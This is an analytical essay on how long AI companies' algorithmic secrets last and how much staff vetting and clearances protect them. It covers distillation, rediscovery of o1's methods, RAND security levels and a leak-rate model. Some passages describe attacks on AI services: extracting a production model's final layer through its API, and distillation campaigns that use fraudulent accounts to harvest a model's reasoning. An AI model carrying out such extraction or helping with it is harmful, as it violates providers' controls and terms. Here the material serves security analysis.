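Companies can at least decide what to put in their own papers. In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing seven current and former Google DeepMind scientists, reported that the company had tightened its rules on publishing research, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). DeepMind now waited six months to release papers it considered strategic, and one researcher could not imagine it releasing the transformer paper today, according to Xataka On's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models*. Besides techniques, the company held back work that showed Google's models performing poorly and work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models, according to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*.

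A six-month embargo gives Google a full six-month lead only if rivals need at least that long to find the method themselves, and the lead then ends when the paper is published. If rivals would take two years, Google gets a quarter of the lead it could have had, and screening its staff more strictly would not recover the other eighteen months. If rivals would take four months, Google's lead is two months shorter than it expected, and it loses some scientific credit by publishing late.

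A company can't control what its rivals publish. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI release many of their models as open weights, which anyone can download, and describe their training methods in detailed reports. When one of them finds a method that OpenAI has kept secret and publishes it, OpenAI loses the lead that method gave it over all other developers, not only the one that found it.

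American companies can also lose an advantage to each other in this way, though they now publish less. Amodei thought that DeepSeek's model fitted the general trend of the cost of a given level of performance falling about fourfold a year. But he was worried because a Chinese company had, for the first time, produced engineering innovations comparable to those of the leading American companies. If he is right, at least one Chinese company can both copy techniques and rediscover them.

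### What a released model reveals

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can see how many layers it has, how they connect and how it divides text into pieces. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that the weights can also reveal some of the innovations used to make them. But the weights don't show which experiments failed, and it is very difficult to work out from them exactly what data the developer used.

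OpenAI, Anthropic and Google mostly sell access to their best models over the internet without releasing the weights. Customers can still measure a model's speed, price and quality, and sometimes they can learn about its design. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Nicholas Carlini and colleagues queried two older OpenAI models and, for less than $20, recovered each model's entire final layer. This also revealed the model's internal width, which OpenAI had not disclosed. The attack used a feature that let customers see and adjust the probabilities of individual words, and OpenAI and Google changed their services in response. The researchers recovered too little of the design for anyone to build a competing model, but they did it with an ordinary customer's access and no help from OpenAI's staff.

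A product also shows rivals that something is possible. Even without technical detail, this can help a rival decide which of many uncertain projects should get its chips. The company could keep the product to itself, but then it would earn nothing from it.

### Distillation

A rival can benefit from a secret without discovering it. In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the output of another, the teacher. The developer writes many questions, collects the teacher's answers, throws out the bad ones and trains the student to produce answers like the rest. If the teacher shows its reasoning, the student can learn to imitate that too. The developer may also have the teacher grade the student's attempts and use the grades as a reward in further training. Companies routinely do this with their own models to make cheaper versions.

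DeepSeek's report on its R1 model shows how effective training on another model's outputs can be. DeepSeek trained an open model with 32 billion parameters in two ways. The model solved 47% of the problems in a difficult mathematics competition after training by trial and error, the method that had produced R1's abilities. It solved 73% when it was instead trained on about 800,000 examples that DeepSeek had prepared largely with R1. So for a model of this size, access to a strong model improved results more than knowing how to train one.

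Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese companies of doing this with its model Claude. Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges from about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. DeepSeek allegedly prompted Claude to imagine the reasoning behind an answer and write it out step by step, or to grade answers against a list of criteria. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

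Seven months later the US government made broader accusations. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names six Chinese companies and calls distillation the core of their development strategy. The agencies think the Chinese government probably knew about the campaigns. China rejects the accusations, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026).

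Anthropic has an interest in this dispute, because it supports export controls on chips and argues that distillation makes the controls look less effective than they are. Its counts of accounts and exchanges are much more specific than a general complaint about copying, but they don't show how much the Chinese models improved as a result. An exchange could be a single question or a long programming task, and most of the answers to three million prompts could be useless to the company that sent them.

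OpenAI told a House of Representatives committee in February 2026 that Chinese developers had moved on from collecting a model's reasoning to more elaborate methods. According to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*, these methods combine synthetic data, large-scale data cleaning and training on preferences. If so, distilling a model this way takes considerable skill. American developers also learn from Chinese models. Tom's Hardware cites a report that Thinking Machines Lab generated early training data for one of its models with Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, which is open to anyone.

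Vetting employees does nothing about distillation, since a distiller doesn't need contact with any employee. Checking customers might help a little. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) reports that the American agencies recommend verifying account holders' identities more strictly and watching for accounts that run around the clock or reach their usage limits as soon as they open. A company that suspects a customer can also quietly give that customer answers from a weaker model or shorten the reasoning. But some distillers buy logs of conversations that other people had through legitimate accounts, and checking who opened those accounts would find only ordinary customers.

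### From o1 to DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi k1.5

OpenAI's o1 is the best recent case for studying how a secret gets out, because the dates are public and the method was valuable. On 12 September 2024, OpenAI released a preview of the model, which worked through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI said it had used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training strengthens whatever led to good ones. It also published charts showing that o1 improved with more of this training and with more time to think. It did not publish the training method and, apart from a few examples, showed users only a summary of the model's reasoning.

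On 20 November, ten weeks after OpenAI's preview, DeepSeek previewed its own reasoning model. On 20 January 2025 it released the full version, R1, and on the same day Moonshot announced Kimi k1.5. Both companies published reports on how they had trained their models, a little over four months after OpenAI's preview.

The two Chinese methods were similar. For an experimental version called R1-Zero, DeepSeek gave a base model problems whose answers a computer could check, had it attempt each problem several times, and rewarded the attempts that did better than the others. DeepSeek used no examples of human reasoning. The model's score on the mathematics competition rose from 16% to 71%. Moonshot also rewarded correct final answers. Neither company trained a second model to judge each step of the reasoning or searched systematically through possible next steps, two more complicated techniques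 that many researchers had expected to be necessary.

DeepSeek already had part of the method when OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024. In February, it had published the algorithm it used to compare attempts, as part of earlier work on mathematics. It presumably learned from o1 that doing much more of this kind of training would produce better results. OpenAI had said so publicly, so its announcement revealed part of the secret.

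There is good evidence that DeepSeek rediscovered at least some of the rest. A week after R1's release, Mark Chen, then OpenAI's chief research officer, wrote publicly that DeepSeek had independently found some of the core ideas behind o1. OpenAI had no obvious reason to give a competitor undue credit. Outsiders also reproduced R1-Zero's basic result on small models within days of reading the report, which suggests the method works without stolen information.

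The dispute is mainly about distillation. The American agencies say that DeepSeek extracted data from American models to help train R1 and its base model, V3. In the version of its report that *Nature* published in September 2025, DeepSeek denied deliberately training on OpenAI's output, though it accepted that the web pages in V3's training data contained some answers written by OpenAI's models. Anthropic's figures can't settle this, because its published account doesn't give dates for DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges.

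Distillation could have made V3 a better starting point. It is less likely to have supplied R1's training method, since nobody can infer a training method from a model's answers, and OpenAI was hiding most of o1's reasoning. Kimi k1.5 is a clearer example of rediscovery. According to Help Net Security, the agencies date Moonshot's distillation to mid-2025 at the latest, some months after k1.5 came out. The distillation could have started earlier, but the public accusation does not cover k1.5.

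A statistical test might one day help with such disputes. Chen and Du (2026), in *Poster*, trained some small models on a teacher model's reasoning and others only on correct answers, then measured how well each could predict what the teacher would write. By comparing a suspect model with both groups, they identified every distilled model at a significance level of 0.02, so the test should wrongly flag about one independent model in fifty. So far they have tried it only on one small teacher and small suspect models of one type. Applying it to R1 would require training comparison models on a far larger scale, and OpenAI would have to supply o1's hidden reasoning.

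The four months also leave out the time before o1's release. Buck traces the model to a project called Q*, which existed by November 2023. On that dating, OpenAI kept the work secret for about ten months and led DeepSeek by roughly fourteen. A spy who gave DeepSeek the method in January 2024 might have saved it a year. The same leak in October would have helped much less, because every capable developer already knew what to look for by then. Vetting is therefore probably most useful while a method is still unannounced, even if rivals catch up soon after the announcement.

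### Secrets that vetted people kept

The o1 case involves too many possible leaks to show how fast rediscovery happens by itself. British signals intelligence provides a better test, because carefully vetted people there kept a secret completely while outsiders were doing similar research.

In the 1960s anyone who wanted to send a coded message first had to share a secret key with the recipient, which was expensive for an army with thousands of radios. In January 1970 James Ellis of the intelligence agency GCHQ wrote an internal paper proving that this was unnecessary in principle. The recipient could hand out one key for locking messages and keep a different one for unlocking them, a method now called public-key cryptography. Ellis couldn't find a mathematical function that would make it practical, and for more than three years neither could his colleagues.

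Clifford Cocks joined GCHQ in September 1973 with a background in number theory. A colleague described the problem to him, and he solved it in an evening, using the fact that multiplying two large prime numbers is easy but working out which two were multiplied is hard. He was at home, where security rules forbade him to write the solution down, so he kept it in his head overnight. A few months later another colleague, Malcolm Williamson, found a second method, which let two people agree on a key in public.

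GCHQ told its American counterpart but nobody else. In November 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman at Stanford published the general idea and a method equivalent to Williamson's. In April 1977 Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found essentially the same method as Cocks. Another academic, Ralph Merkle, had begun working on the problem as a student in 1974. GCHQ did not reveal its own work until December 1997.

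No leak to any of these academics is known. GCHQ's vetting did fail in the case of Geoffrey Prime, a linguist there who passed it and sold secrets to the Soviet Union from 1968 until 1977. But nothing suggests that he knew about public-key cryptography or that Stanford learned it from Moscow. As far as anyone can tell, GCHQ protected this secret for almost 28 years, but its exclusive knowledge of the main idea lasted less than seven, and better vetting could not have extended that.

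Other secrets last longer. Differential cryptanalysis is a way of breaking ciphers by encrypting pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way and studying how the difference changes. The IBM team that designed the Data Encryption Standard, an American government cipher, knew about the technique by 1974. The team designed the cipher to resist it, then kept quiet at the request of the National Security Agency. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published the technique in 1990, and Don Coppersmith, a member of the IBM team, disclosed the team's earlier knowledge in 1994.

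The gap was about sixteen years, even though the finished cipher was public from the 1970s. Many cryptographers studied it closely without understanding the clue it contained, and some suspected that the agency had hidden a weakness in it.

| Insight | First found | Found again | Gap | Did the second group know it was possible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public-key cryptography, the general idea | Ellis at GCHQ, January 1970 | Diffie and Hellman, published November 1976 | Nearly 7 years | No |
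| A practical method based on prime numbers | Cocks at GCHQ, late 1973 | Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, April 1977 | About 3.5 years | Diffie and Hellman had described what to look for |
| Differential cryptanalysis | IBM, by 1974 | Biham and Shamir, published 1990 | About 16 years | No |
| Training a model to reason at length | OpenAI, by November 2023 | DeepSeek and Moonshot, published January 2025 | About 14 months | Yes, from September 2024 |

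Rediscovery seems to go much faster once somebody has said clearly what to look for. Rivest, Shamir and Adleman took about five months after Diffie and Hellman's paper, DeepSeek and Moonshot took about four after o1, and Cocks took one evening. An AI company that sells a new capability has to tell its rivals what to look for, which GCHQ never had to do.

AI has far more researchers than academic cryptography had in the 1970s, which should also make rediscovery quicker. But cryptographers could work with pencil and paper, while an AI researcher may need thousands of chips to find out whether an idea works. Gundlach and colleagues warn that some of the best ideas look unimpressive in small experiments, so a rival short of chips might try the right method, see little benefit and give up. In that case, export controls would help keep the secret.

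### How often people find the same thing twice

Public-key cryptography may be a typical case. In 1961 the sociologist Robert Merton argued that it is normal for several scientists to make the same discovery independently. He and Elinor Barber had studied 264 such cases in detail. Two people had made the discovery in 179 of them, three people in 51, and nine people in two. Merton thought this happened because scientists build on the same earlier work and face the same problems. In his view, a particular genius might speed up a discovery, but others would usually have made it eventually.

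A list of discoveries made more than once can't show how many were made only once. Merton answered that many discoveries that seem unique are hidden duplicates, because scientists often abandon their work when they learn that somebody else has published first. His point is reasonable, and it applies more strongly to industrial secrets, because if OpenAI doesn't publish a method, DeepSeek's researchers have no reason to stop looking for it.

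For AI companies, however, how long rediscovery takes matters more than whether it happens. Some of the discoveries on Merton's list were almost simultaneous, while others were decades apart. A method that a rival would certainly find in five years is a permanent secret for most commercial purposes, because a better technique will probably have replaced it by then.

### The four-month lag

People who think AI secrets don't last often point to how closely open-weight models follow closed ones. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in 2026 that the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about four months. It estimates the lag by comparing when the two kinds of model reach similar scores on an index that combines many benchmarks. If the lag measured how long a secret lasts, stopping a theft would rarely protect a secret for more than about four months.

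But the lag measures performance, and a developer can match a rival model's performance without knowing how the rival achieved it. It can use more computing power, use a different method that works about as well, or distil the rival's model by training on its outputs. Buck accepts that the open-weight developers probably did a good deal of distilling, and that the performance gap therefore makes their algorithms look closer to the frontier than they are.

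Differences in computing power can also distort the comparison in the opposite direction. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite public reports that DeepSeek's models competed with leading American ones on several benchmarks despite using about a tenth of the computing power. A company that trails by four months with a tenth of the chips may not be behind in algorithms. It might even be ahead and have secrets of its own to protect.

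The lag between model releases can also differ greatly from the time a method stayed secret, as o1 shows. Suppose that a company discovers a method in January 2026 and releases a model that uses it in July. An open-weight developer distils that model and matches its scores in November, but does not work out the method until November 2027. The lag is four months, but the secret lasted 22 months. If the open-weight developer had instead found the method by itself in March 2026 and spent until November training a model with it, the lag would still be four months, but the secret would have lasted only two.

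Companies may also delay releases for reasons unrelated to secrecy. If a safety concern keeps a closed model off the market for three months, open-weight models will appear three months closer, although nobody has learned anything. And the best open-weight model may not come from the rival a government has in mind, since a Chinese company can also keep its strongest model closed.

To measure how long secrets last, researchers would need to know when each developer first had each method. Companies have these dates in their records but are reluctant to share them, and a company that published a dated list of its discoveries would tell its rivals what to look for.

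## What a clearance regime adds to screening

Rivals will eventually find many secrets themselves, but until then a developer can limit how much its staff give away. A background check helps little because most people who talk, change jobs or publish are loyal. The main reply to the case against relying on vetting is that a clearance regime also restrains loyal people. A researcher who would never sell a secret still has to learn what is secret, report certain contacts, stay out of projects she doesn't work on and submit her papers for approval.

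### Duties for people who have passed

Employers use security briefings to reduce careless talk. A general warning about spies is of limited use to a researcher who doesn't know which of her results are confidential. Under RAND's framework, a company also labels each document, for example as "restricted" or "highly restricted", gives each protected project a codeword, and teaches the people on that project what they may tell colleagues outside it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues don't estimate how much such training reduces leaks. It probably works best for information that somebody has written down and labelled. Researchers also have unlabelled knowledge that a competitor might pay well for, such as a sense that a certain kind of experiment is a waste of time.

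Contact reporting can expose attempts to coax secrets out of researchers. SEAD-3, a companion to the SEAD-4 adjudication guidelines, requires Americans with clearances to report close and continuing relationships with foreign nationals, private trips abroad and attempts to draw classified information out of them. Any one report may look harmless, but if five researchers separately mention the same friendly man at conferences, a security officer who reads all five reports can notice the pattern.

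This duty is weak because successful elicitation feels like an ordinary chat, so the victim thinks she has nothing to report. If a company instead required staff to report every conversation about AI with an outsider, 2,000 employees having one such conversation a week would file more than 100,000 reports a year, and the security team would probably read few of them properly. Government rules also concentrate on foreigners. They would not cover lunch with a former colleague who now works for another American company, although a developer might lose more that way.

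Exit procedures and continuing secrecy duties cover employees who change jobs. At the second of RAND's five security levels, a departing employee loses access to internal systems, returns her devices, confirms that she has deleted company data from her personal accounts, and is reminded of what she agreed to keep secret. People with government clearances sign a secrecy agreement that binds them for life. The reminder may help an honest person who hadn't realised that something she remembers is proprietary, but she will still remember which experiments failed.

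Publication review stops a company's own papers from revealing its secrets, but it has no effect on what rivals publish. It is probably the most reliable of these duties, because a reviewer can read a paper before outsiders do, which is impossible with a conversation.

### RAND's five levels

Each of RAND's levels describes the security a company would need against a stronger class of attacker than the one before, and includes everything in the levels below it. This table lists the attackers and the main measures that affect staff for each level.

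| Level | Attacker | Main new measures for staff |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur with several days and up to $1,000 | Nondisclosure agreements that mention insights |
| 2 | One professional hacker with several weeks and up to $10,000 | Need-to-know sharing, security training, exit procedures, protection for whistleblowers |
| 3 | Ten professionals with several months and up to $1 million, or a disloyal insider | Background screening of new hires in relevant jobs, formal compartments, monitoring for unusual computer use |
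| 4 | A state-backed team of 100 with a year and up to $10 million | Relationship reporting, approval for foreign travel, publication review, searches on leaving secure areas |
| 5 | A leading state's top-priority operation, with 1,000 people, several years and up to $1 billion | Cleared staff, no remote work, nobody in two of the most sensitive compartments, possibly living on site |

Need-to-know sharing, training and exit procedures are cheap and come before any background screening. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think most developers of proprietary AI systems either already take the measures in the first two levels or should want to. A company that started with clearances would pay for one of the most expensive measures while its training recipes might still be in a chat channel that everyone could read.

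RAND's experts were considering which measures would stop which attackers, so this order is weaker evidence about innocent leaks, such as those between friends talking about work. If the aim were only to reduce innocent leaks, publication review might belong at level two, since it costs much less than most of the other measures at level four. RAND also presents the levels as a rough guide and warns against using them as a checklist.

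### Why compartments come before clearances

RAND makes compartmentalisation the central principle for protecting insights. A company can limit how many places an insight is stored and how many people know all of it, even though it can't lock the insight away on a few guarded servers as it can with model weights. This helps against spies, stolen passwords and careless conversation, and the company doesn't have to predict who will be disloyal.

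Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary company. One team has a secret recipe for training models with much less computing power. Dr. Chen, who works on another team, needs to know how well the recipe works with different mixtures of data. If the company has no compartments, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read, and Dr. Chen downloads it to her laptop.

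At level two, Dr. Chen asks her manager, and the other team's leader sends only a summary of how the results depend on the data. At level three, a researcher cleared for the recipe's compartment prepares the summary, the company logs the transfer, and software raises an alert because the two compartments have never exchanged anything. At level four, two people must approve the request, Dr. Chen's copy contains a marker that would identify it if it leaked, and her team's encryption keys cannot open the other team's files. At level five, she doesn't know who works on the recipe. Her request goes through administrators who may not see the technical content, and someone carries the answer across by hand on a storage device.

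The story is mainly about what a hacker could get by breaking into Dr. Chen's account, but it applies equally to what she could let slip in conversation. From level two onwards, she could reveal that the recipe exists and how it responds to different data. That might help a rival decide what to try, but it is much less than the recipe itself. The team that developed the recipe still knows all of it, and its members could let it slip too.

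Compartments also protect long, complex secrets better than short ones. A company can divide a pipeline of tens of thousands of lines among several teams so that nobody can describe all of it. Splitting up a trick that fits into one sentence isn't useful, so the company has to limit how many people learn it. That may be difficult if every training run uses the trick.

Suppose a foreign intelligence service has trained an agent and got her a job at the company. At level four, separate encryption keys should confine her to one compartment even if nobody ever suspects her. At level five, a clearance investigation might keep her out altogether. RAND considers this a more direct defence against planted staff, though still an imperfect one. Ana Montes and Kendall Myers, for example, both passed their checks and spied for Cuba for many years.

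A compartment therefore limits the damage when a clearance fails, but less so if the agent is good at her job. Montes became her agency's top official on Cuba, the subject her handlers cared about most. An agent who came to lead an AI company's most important project would be inside that project's compartment and would probably also decide who else could enter.

### Tents at OpenAI

OpenAI has tried something similar. In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that it had introduced "information tenting", which let employees access only the projects they had specific clearance for. OpenAI had also taken many internal systems offline and introduced biometric access controls, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security*. It had begun vetting staff more thoroughly too, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025). With all these measures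 in place, it would be hard to tell which one had prevented a leak.

The best-known tent covered the reasoning model o1, codenamed Strawberry. Only people with access to the project could discuss it in shared parts of the office. Some employees found the restrictions almost unworkable. "You either had everything or nothing," one person told the Financial Times, according to Maginative's *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown*, which adds that OpenAI later refined the system. City AM's *OpenAI’s security crackdown signals new AI battle* reported that tenting had frustrated some teams and slowed collaboration. These are the impressions of a few unnamed people, and nobody has published a measure of how much the work slowed.

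It is also unclear how much the tent protected. It may have helped OpenAI keep its reasoning work secret for about ten months before the o1 preview. After the preview it could protect only the details, and DeepSeek and Moonshot published similar methods about four months later.

The tents may also have failed to keep some project information secret. A Reuters report carried by NDTV in November 2026 said staff could read much of OpenAI's code, so an employee outside a tent might have been unable to discuss a project but able to read some of its code, unless OpenAI kept that code in a restricted repository. Three people familiar with OpenAI's practices said it had not regularly reviewed the security of its internal tools, such as the isolated environments where researchers test new models. OpenAI says it now does, and was planning another round of security work in November.

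Some outsiders are getting more access. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations that will assess the safety of its models, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Depending on the assessment, they may see source code and training data and question researchers. One of the four, Apollo Research, will have a team of six working inside the company for four months. Anthropic's agreement with METR, another outside evaluator, sets clearer limits. Anthropic's employees may share information with METR's staff except in certain categories, including model architectures, which Anthropic thinks have a high risk of leaking, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. These exceptions protect the designs but make it harder for METR to judge whether a new design is safe.

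### Slower research and quieter staff

RAND's experts largely agreed that strict security is expensive, and those who worried about the cost generally did not dispute the need for it. The experts disagreed about whether the benefits would justify the cost in a particular company. Experts from traditional cybersecurity also doubted the value of advanced physical measures such as soundproofing, which experts from the intelligence community mostly considered essential against a hostile state.

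Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect security to constrain work noticeably from level three upwards. They think it would probably change how the whole organisation operates at levels four and five. The rule against working in two top compartments is particularly awkward for AI research, where people often need to combine ideas from different areas. Someone who understands both the data and the training method may see an improvement that neither team would find alone.

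If the security slows research by 10%, the figure Aschenbrenner was prepared to accept, the company makes about 10.8 months of progress in a year instead of 12. To improve its position against a rival, it must then deprive that rival of leaks worth more than 1.2 months of progress each year. The security is worth the slowdown if the rival would otherwise get several major methods 12 months early, but not if the rival would have found them all within a few weeks. Nobody has measured the slowdown at an AI company, and Aschenbrenner's 10% was not based on a measurement either.

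Secrecy rules can also make people reluctant to talk about safety. In the autumn of 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers after investigating a leak about the design of its models. The company suspected them of giving information to an outside safety researcher and said they had violated clear policies on sensitive information, according to Hindustan Times. The three say they have never shared confidential information outside the company, and that OpenAI never explained in writing what they had mishandled.

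OpenAI says it did not fire the three employees for raising safety concerns. One of them, Tomek Korbak, says colleagues are now afraid to raise such concerns or talk to outside groups. Even if OpenAI is right about what the three did, other employees may decide it is safer to stay silent. Some of that silence protects secrets, but some may keep an outside evaluator from hearing about a dangerous design. RAND includes whistleblower protection at level two, before any screening, but that protection covers people who report security problems rather than unsafe models.

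### Shutting out foreign researchers

At level five, RAND would restrict certain insights to people inside a single national clearance system and would not routinely share them with foreign staff. The United States normally grants clearances only to citizens, so a permanent resident who had worked at the company for ten years could lose access to her own research.

As Khawam and Schnabel recount, the Commerce Department told Anthropic on 12 June 2026 that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to its models Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not screen its users by nationality, so it suspended both models worldwide and stopped its own foreign employees from using them. The department lifted the controls on 30 June after two weeks of negotiation. The order concerned finished models, but a similar rule for algorithmic secrets would stop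 foreign employees from doing much of the research.

Khawam and Schnabel suggest how many people such rules could affect by citing the Center for Security and Emerging Technology's estimate that roughly 70% of leading researchers in the United States were foreign-born or foreign-educated. A citizenship rule would exclude a smaller share, because the estimate includes naturalised citizens and people born in America who studied abroad.

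The second comes from the Global AI Talent Tracker by MacroPolo, an American think tank, which recorded where authors at leading AI conferences earned their first degrees. Khawam and Schnabel report that 38% of researchers at NeurIPS 2024 and other leading conferences earned theirs in China, up from 29% five years earlier. But in the tracker's edition on NeurIPS 2022, the share was 47% among top authors worldwide and 38% among those working at American institutions. The 38% that Khawam and Schnabel report may therefore describe only researchers in America. A Chinese degree also doesn't show whether someone has since become an American citizen. AI companies don't publish figures for their own staff, so outsiders can't tell how many people a company like OpenAI would have to remove from its most secret projects.

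A company can be strict without excluding everyone from abroad. Khawam and Schnabel recommend technology control plans, which defence contractors and chip-makers have long used to decide who may see restricted technology. They cite an American arms-export rule that does not bar access on nationality alone. For certain transfers, an employer can instead check whether someone regularly travels to particular countries, does business there or keeps in touch with those countries' agents. This would let many foreign researchers keep working, but not all. For some technology, the company would still need a licence for each foreign employee, who could not do the restricted work while waiting for a decision. American policy under the arms-export rules is to refuse licences for Chinese nationals.

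Even milder duties burden some researchers more than others. Needing approval for foreign travel is a small nuisance to someone whose family lives in Ohio, but a serious one to someone whose parents live in Shanghai or Tehran. Chinese companies may be imposing harsher rules on their staff. DeepSeek's employees have reportedly had to surrender their passports, according to The Decoder. If such reports are accurate, American companies have an advantage in recruiting people who value their freedom to travel, and would lose some of that advantage if they adopted similar restrictions.

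### What happened to Qian Xuesen

Qian Xuesen, a Chinese aerodynamicist who came to the United States in 1935, is the best-known example of what a country can lose by excluding a scientist. He joined the rocket group at the California Institute of Technology that grew into the Jet Propulsion Laboratory. He held a security clearance during the Second World War, and in 1945 the American military sent him to Germany to question captured rocket engineers, including Wernher von Braun. In 1949 he applied for American citizenship.

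In June 1950 the US government withdrew the rocket scientist Qian Xuesen's clearance over allegations that he had belonged to the Communist Party in the 1930s, which he denied. Without it he could not continue much of his work, and he decided to return to China. Officials then stopped him from leaving, searched his papers and detained him for about two weeks. They began deportation proceedings against him as a suspected communist, but also kept him in the country because they feared what he knew. He lived under restrictions until 1955, when the government let him go while negotiating with China over captured Americans.

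Dan Kimball, who was under secretary of the Navy when Qian lost his clearance, later called forcing him out "the stupidest thing this country ever did." China put Qian in charge of its new missile research academy in 1956, and it successfully tested a missile of its own design in 1964. In 1966 it fired one carrying a nuclear warhead.

The five-year delay made some of Qian's secret knowledge out of date, as officials had hoped, but it did much less to weaken his ability to organise a large research programme, choose among designs and train young engineers. China probably needed these skills most, and no rule about classified documents could have taken them from him. An AI company that excluded a senior researcher and made her wait a year before joining a competitor would face a similar problem, because she would keep her judgement about how to run a large training project even if her newest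 secrets had lost their value.

Excluding Qian probably did move know-how to China. He had lived in America for fifteen years and wanted to become a citizen. But he also had an elderly father in China and might have gone back anyway. China's missile programme also received missiles, drawings and technical advisers from the Soviet Union in the late 1950s, and it might have succeeded without him, though probably later.

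People also remember Qian because his story is striking. Many American scientists lost clearances in those years, and most didn't go on to run a foreign weapons programme. Oppenheimer lost his in 1954 and stayed in Princeton. Excluding Klaus Fuchs, by contrast, would have kept detailed bomb designs from the Soviet Union. The cases of Qian and Fuchs show that a government can lose know-how by excluding or trusting the wrong person, but not which happens more often.

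China also had very few people with Qian's experience in 1955. More than half of the DeepSeek researchers whose careers Zegart and Johnston traced had never studied or worked abroad, so a single returning researcher would probably matter less to China's AI industry than Qian did to its missile programme. But an American rule that excluded every Chinese national could send back hundreds.

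## What share of the loss vetting could remove

Excluding researchers has significant drawbacks, so a company or government needs some idea of how much secrecy it would gain. Nobody has the data to calculate this directly, but a simple model can separate the factors involved. The model's estimates vary widely from one secret to another.

### A race between the channels

A particular rival can get a particular algorithmic secret through five channels: rediscovery, papers and products, job moves and conversations, break-ins, and disloyal insiders. Each channel has a leak rate, the expected number of times a year that the secret would reach the rival through it. A rate of 0.5 means one leak every two years on average, and a 39% chance of at least one leak within a year.

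In the model, each rate is constant and the channels are independent, so a leak through one doesn't change the chance of a leak through another. The rates add up to a total, *L*, and the expected head start is 1/*L* years. Only the first leak counts, because the rival gains nothing by learning the same thing twice.

Let *v* be the leak rate from insider theft, and *e* the fraction of it that vetting stops. With vetting, the expected head start in years becomes

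1/(*L* − *ev*).

The share of secrets that first reach the rival through an insider is *v*/*L*. Premise 2, that most know-how reaches rivals without disloyalty, roughly means that this share is below half. But the share is a poor guide to how much time vetting gains, because it counts a theft in full even if the rival would soon have had the secret anyway.

Vetting lengthens the head start by the proportion *ev*/(*L* − *ev*). Removing a tenth of the total leak rate *L* therefore lengthens it by 11%, and removing half doubles it. If insiders account for less than half of *L*, even perfect vetting cannot double the head start.

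### A compact idea and a long recipe

Suppose a company has two secrets. One is an idea that a researcher could explain in a sentence. The other is a long recipe that is hard to rediscover and leaves no trace in the company's products, and the company never publishes it. All the rates in this example are invented, and the rate of insider theft is the same for both secrets.

| | Compact idea | Hard-to-rediscover recipe |
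|---|---|---|
| Rediscovery | 1.0 a year | 0.1 a year |
| Papers and products | 0.5 | 0 |
| Job moves and talk | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Intrusion | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Insider theft | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Total leak rate | 3.0 | 0.8 |
| Share of first arrivals through an insider | 1 in 6 | 5 in 8 |
| Expected head start without vetting | 4.0 months | 15 months |
| If vetting stops half of insider theft | 4.4 months | About 22 months |
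| If vetting stops all of it | 4.8 months | 40 months |

Vetting that stops half of all insider theft would keep the compact idea secret about 11 days longer and the recipe nearly seven months longer. The rate of insider theft is the same in both columns, so the whole difference comes from how much more slowly the recipe would leak without insider theft.

A check at the hiring stage would probably stop fewer than half of insiders. If it stops only the roughly 9% estimated earlier to arrive with a plan to steal, it adds two days to the head start on the compact idea and a little under a month to the head start on the recipe. Later checks and deterrence would add more time, but nobody knows how much.

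The 40 months in the last row also flatters vetting, because the recipe may be obsolete long before then. If a secret is worthless after *T* years, the developer's expected time of exclusive use is

(1 − exp(−*LT*))/*L*.

Suppose the recipe and the compact idea each last two years. Without vetting, the developer has the recipe to itself for about 12 of the 24 months and loses the other 12. Stopping half of insider theft recovers 2.6 months, or about a fifth of the loss, and stopping all of it recovers about half. On the compact idea, the developer loses 20 of the 24 months without vetting. Vetting recovers 2% of that loss if it stops half of insider theft and 4% if it stops all of it.

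Two people who agree on how many spies there are can still disagree completely about how much vetting would help, if one thinks of an algorithmic secret as a clever trick and the other thinks of it as a training pipeline.

### Controls that help each other

The value of vetting also depends on what else the company does. Suppose that, for the compact idea, the company first halves the leaks through papers and products, through moves and talk, and through intrusion. The total leak rate drops from 3.0 to 2.25, and the head start grows from 4.0 to 5.3 months. If vetting then halves insider theft, the head start grows to 6.0 months. Vetting adds 0.7 months, compared with 0.4 without the other measures, although it stops the same number of thieves. The gain is larger because a secret saved from a thief now takes longer, on average, to leak in some other way.

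Health economists have studied the same effect. *Longevity Complementarities under Competing Risks* (Dow, Philipson and Sala-i-Martin, 1999) argued that officials who judge a health programme only by its effect on one disease may seriously underestimate its value. A child vaccinated against measles may still die of malaria, so the vaccine saves more years of life where malaria is under control. *Health investment complementarities under competing risks*, a working paper by Dow, Philipson and colleagues, adds that because nobody can die twice, it is wasteful to spend resources on any cause of death except the most immediate. For the company with the compact idea, this is a reason to deal with publication, chat channels and stolen passwords before paying for expensive background investigations.

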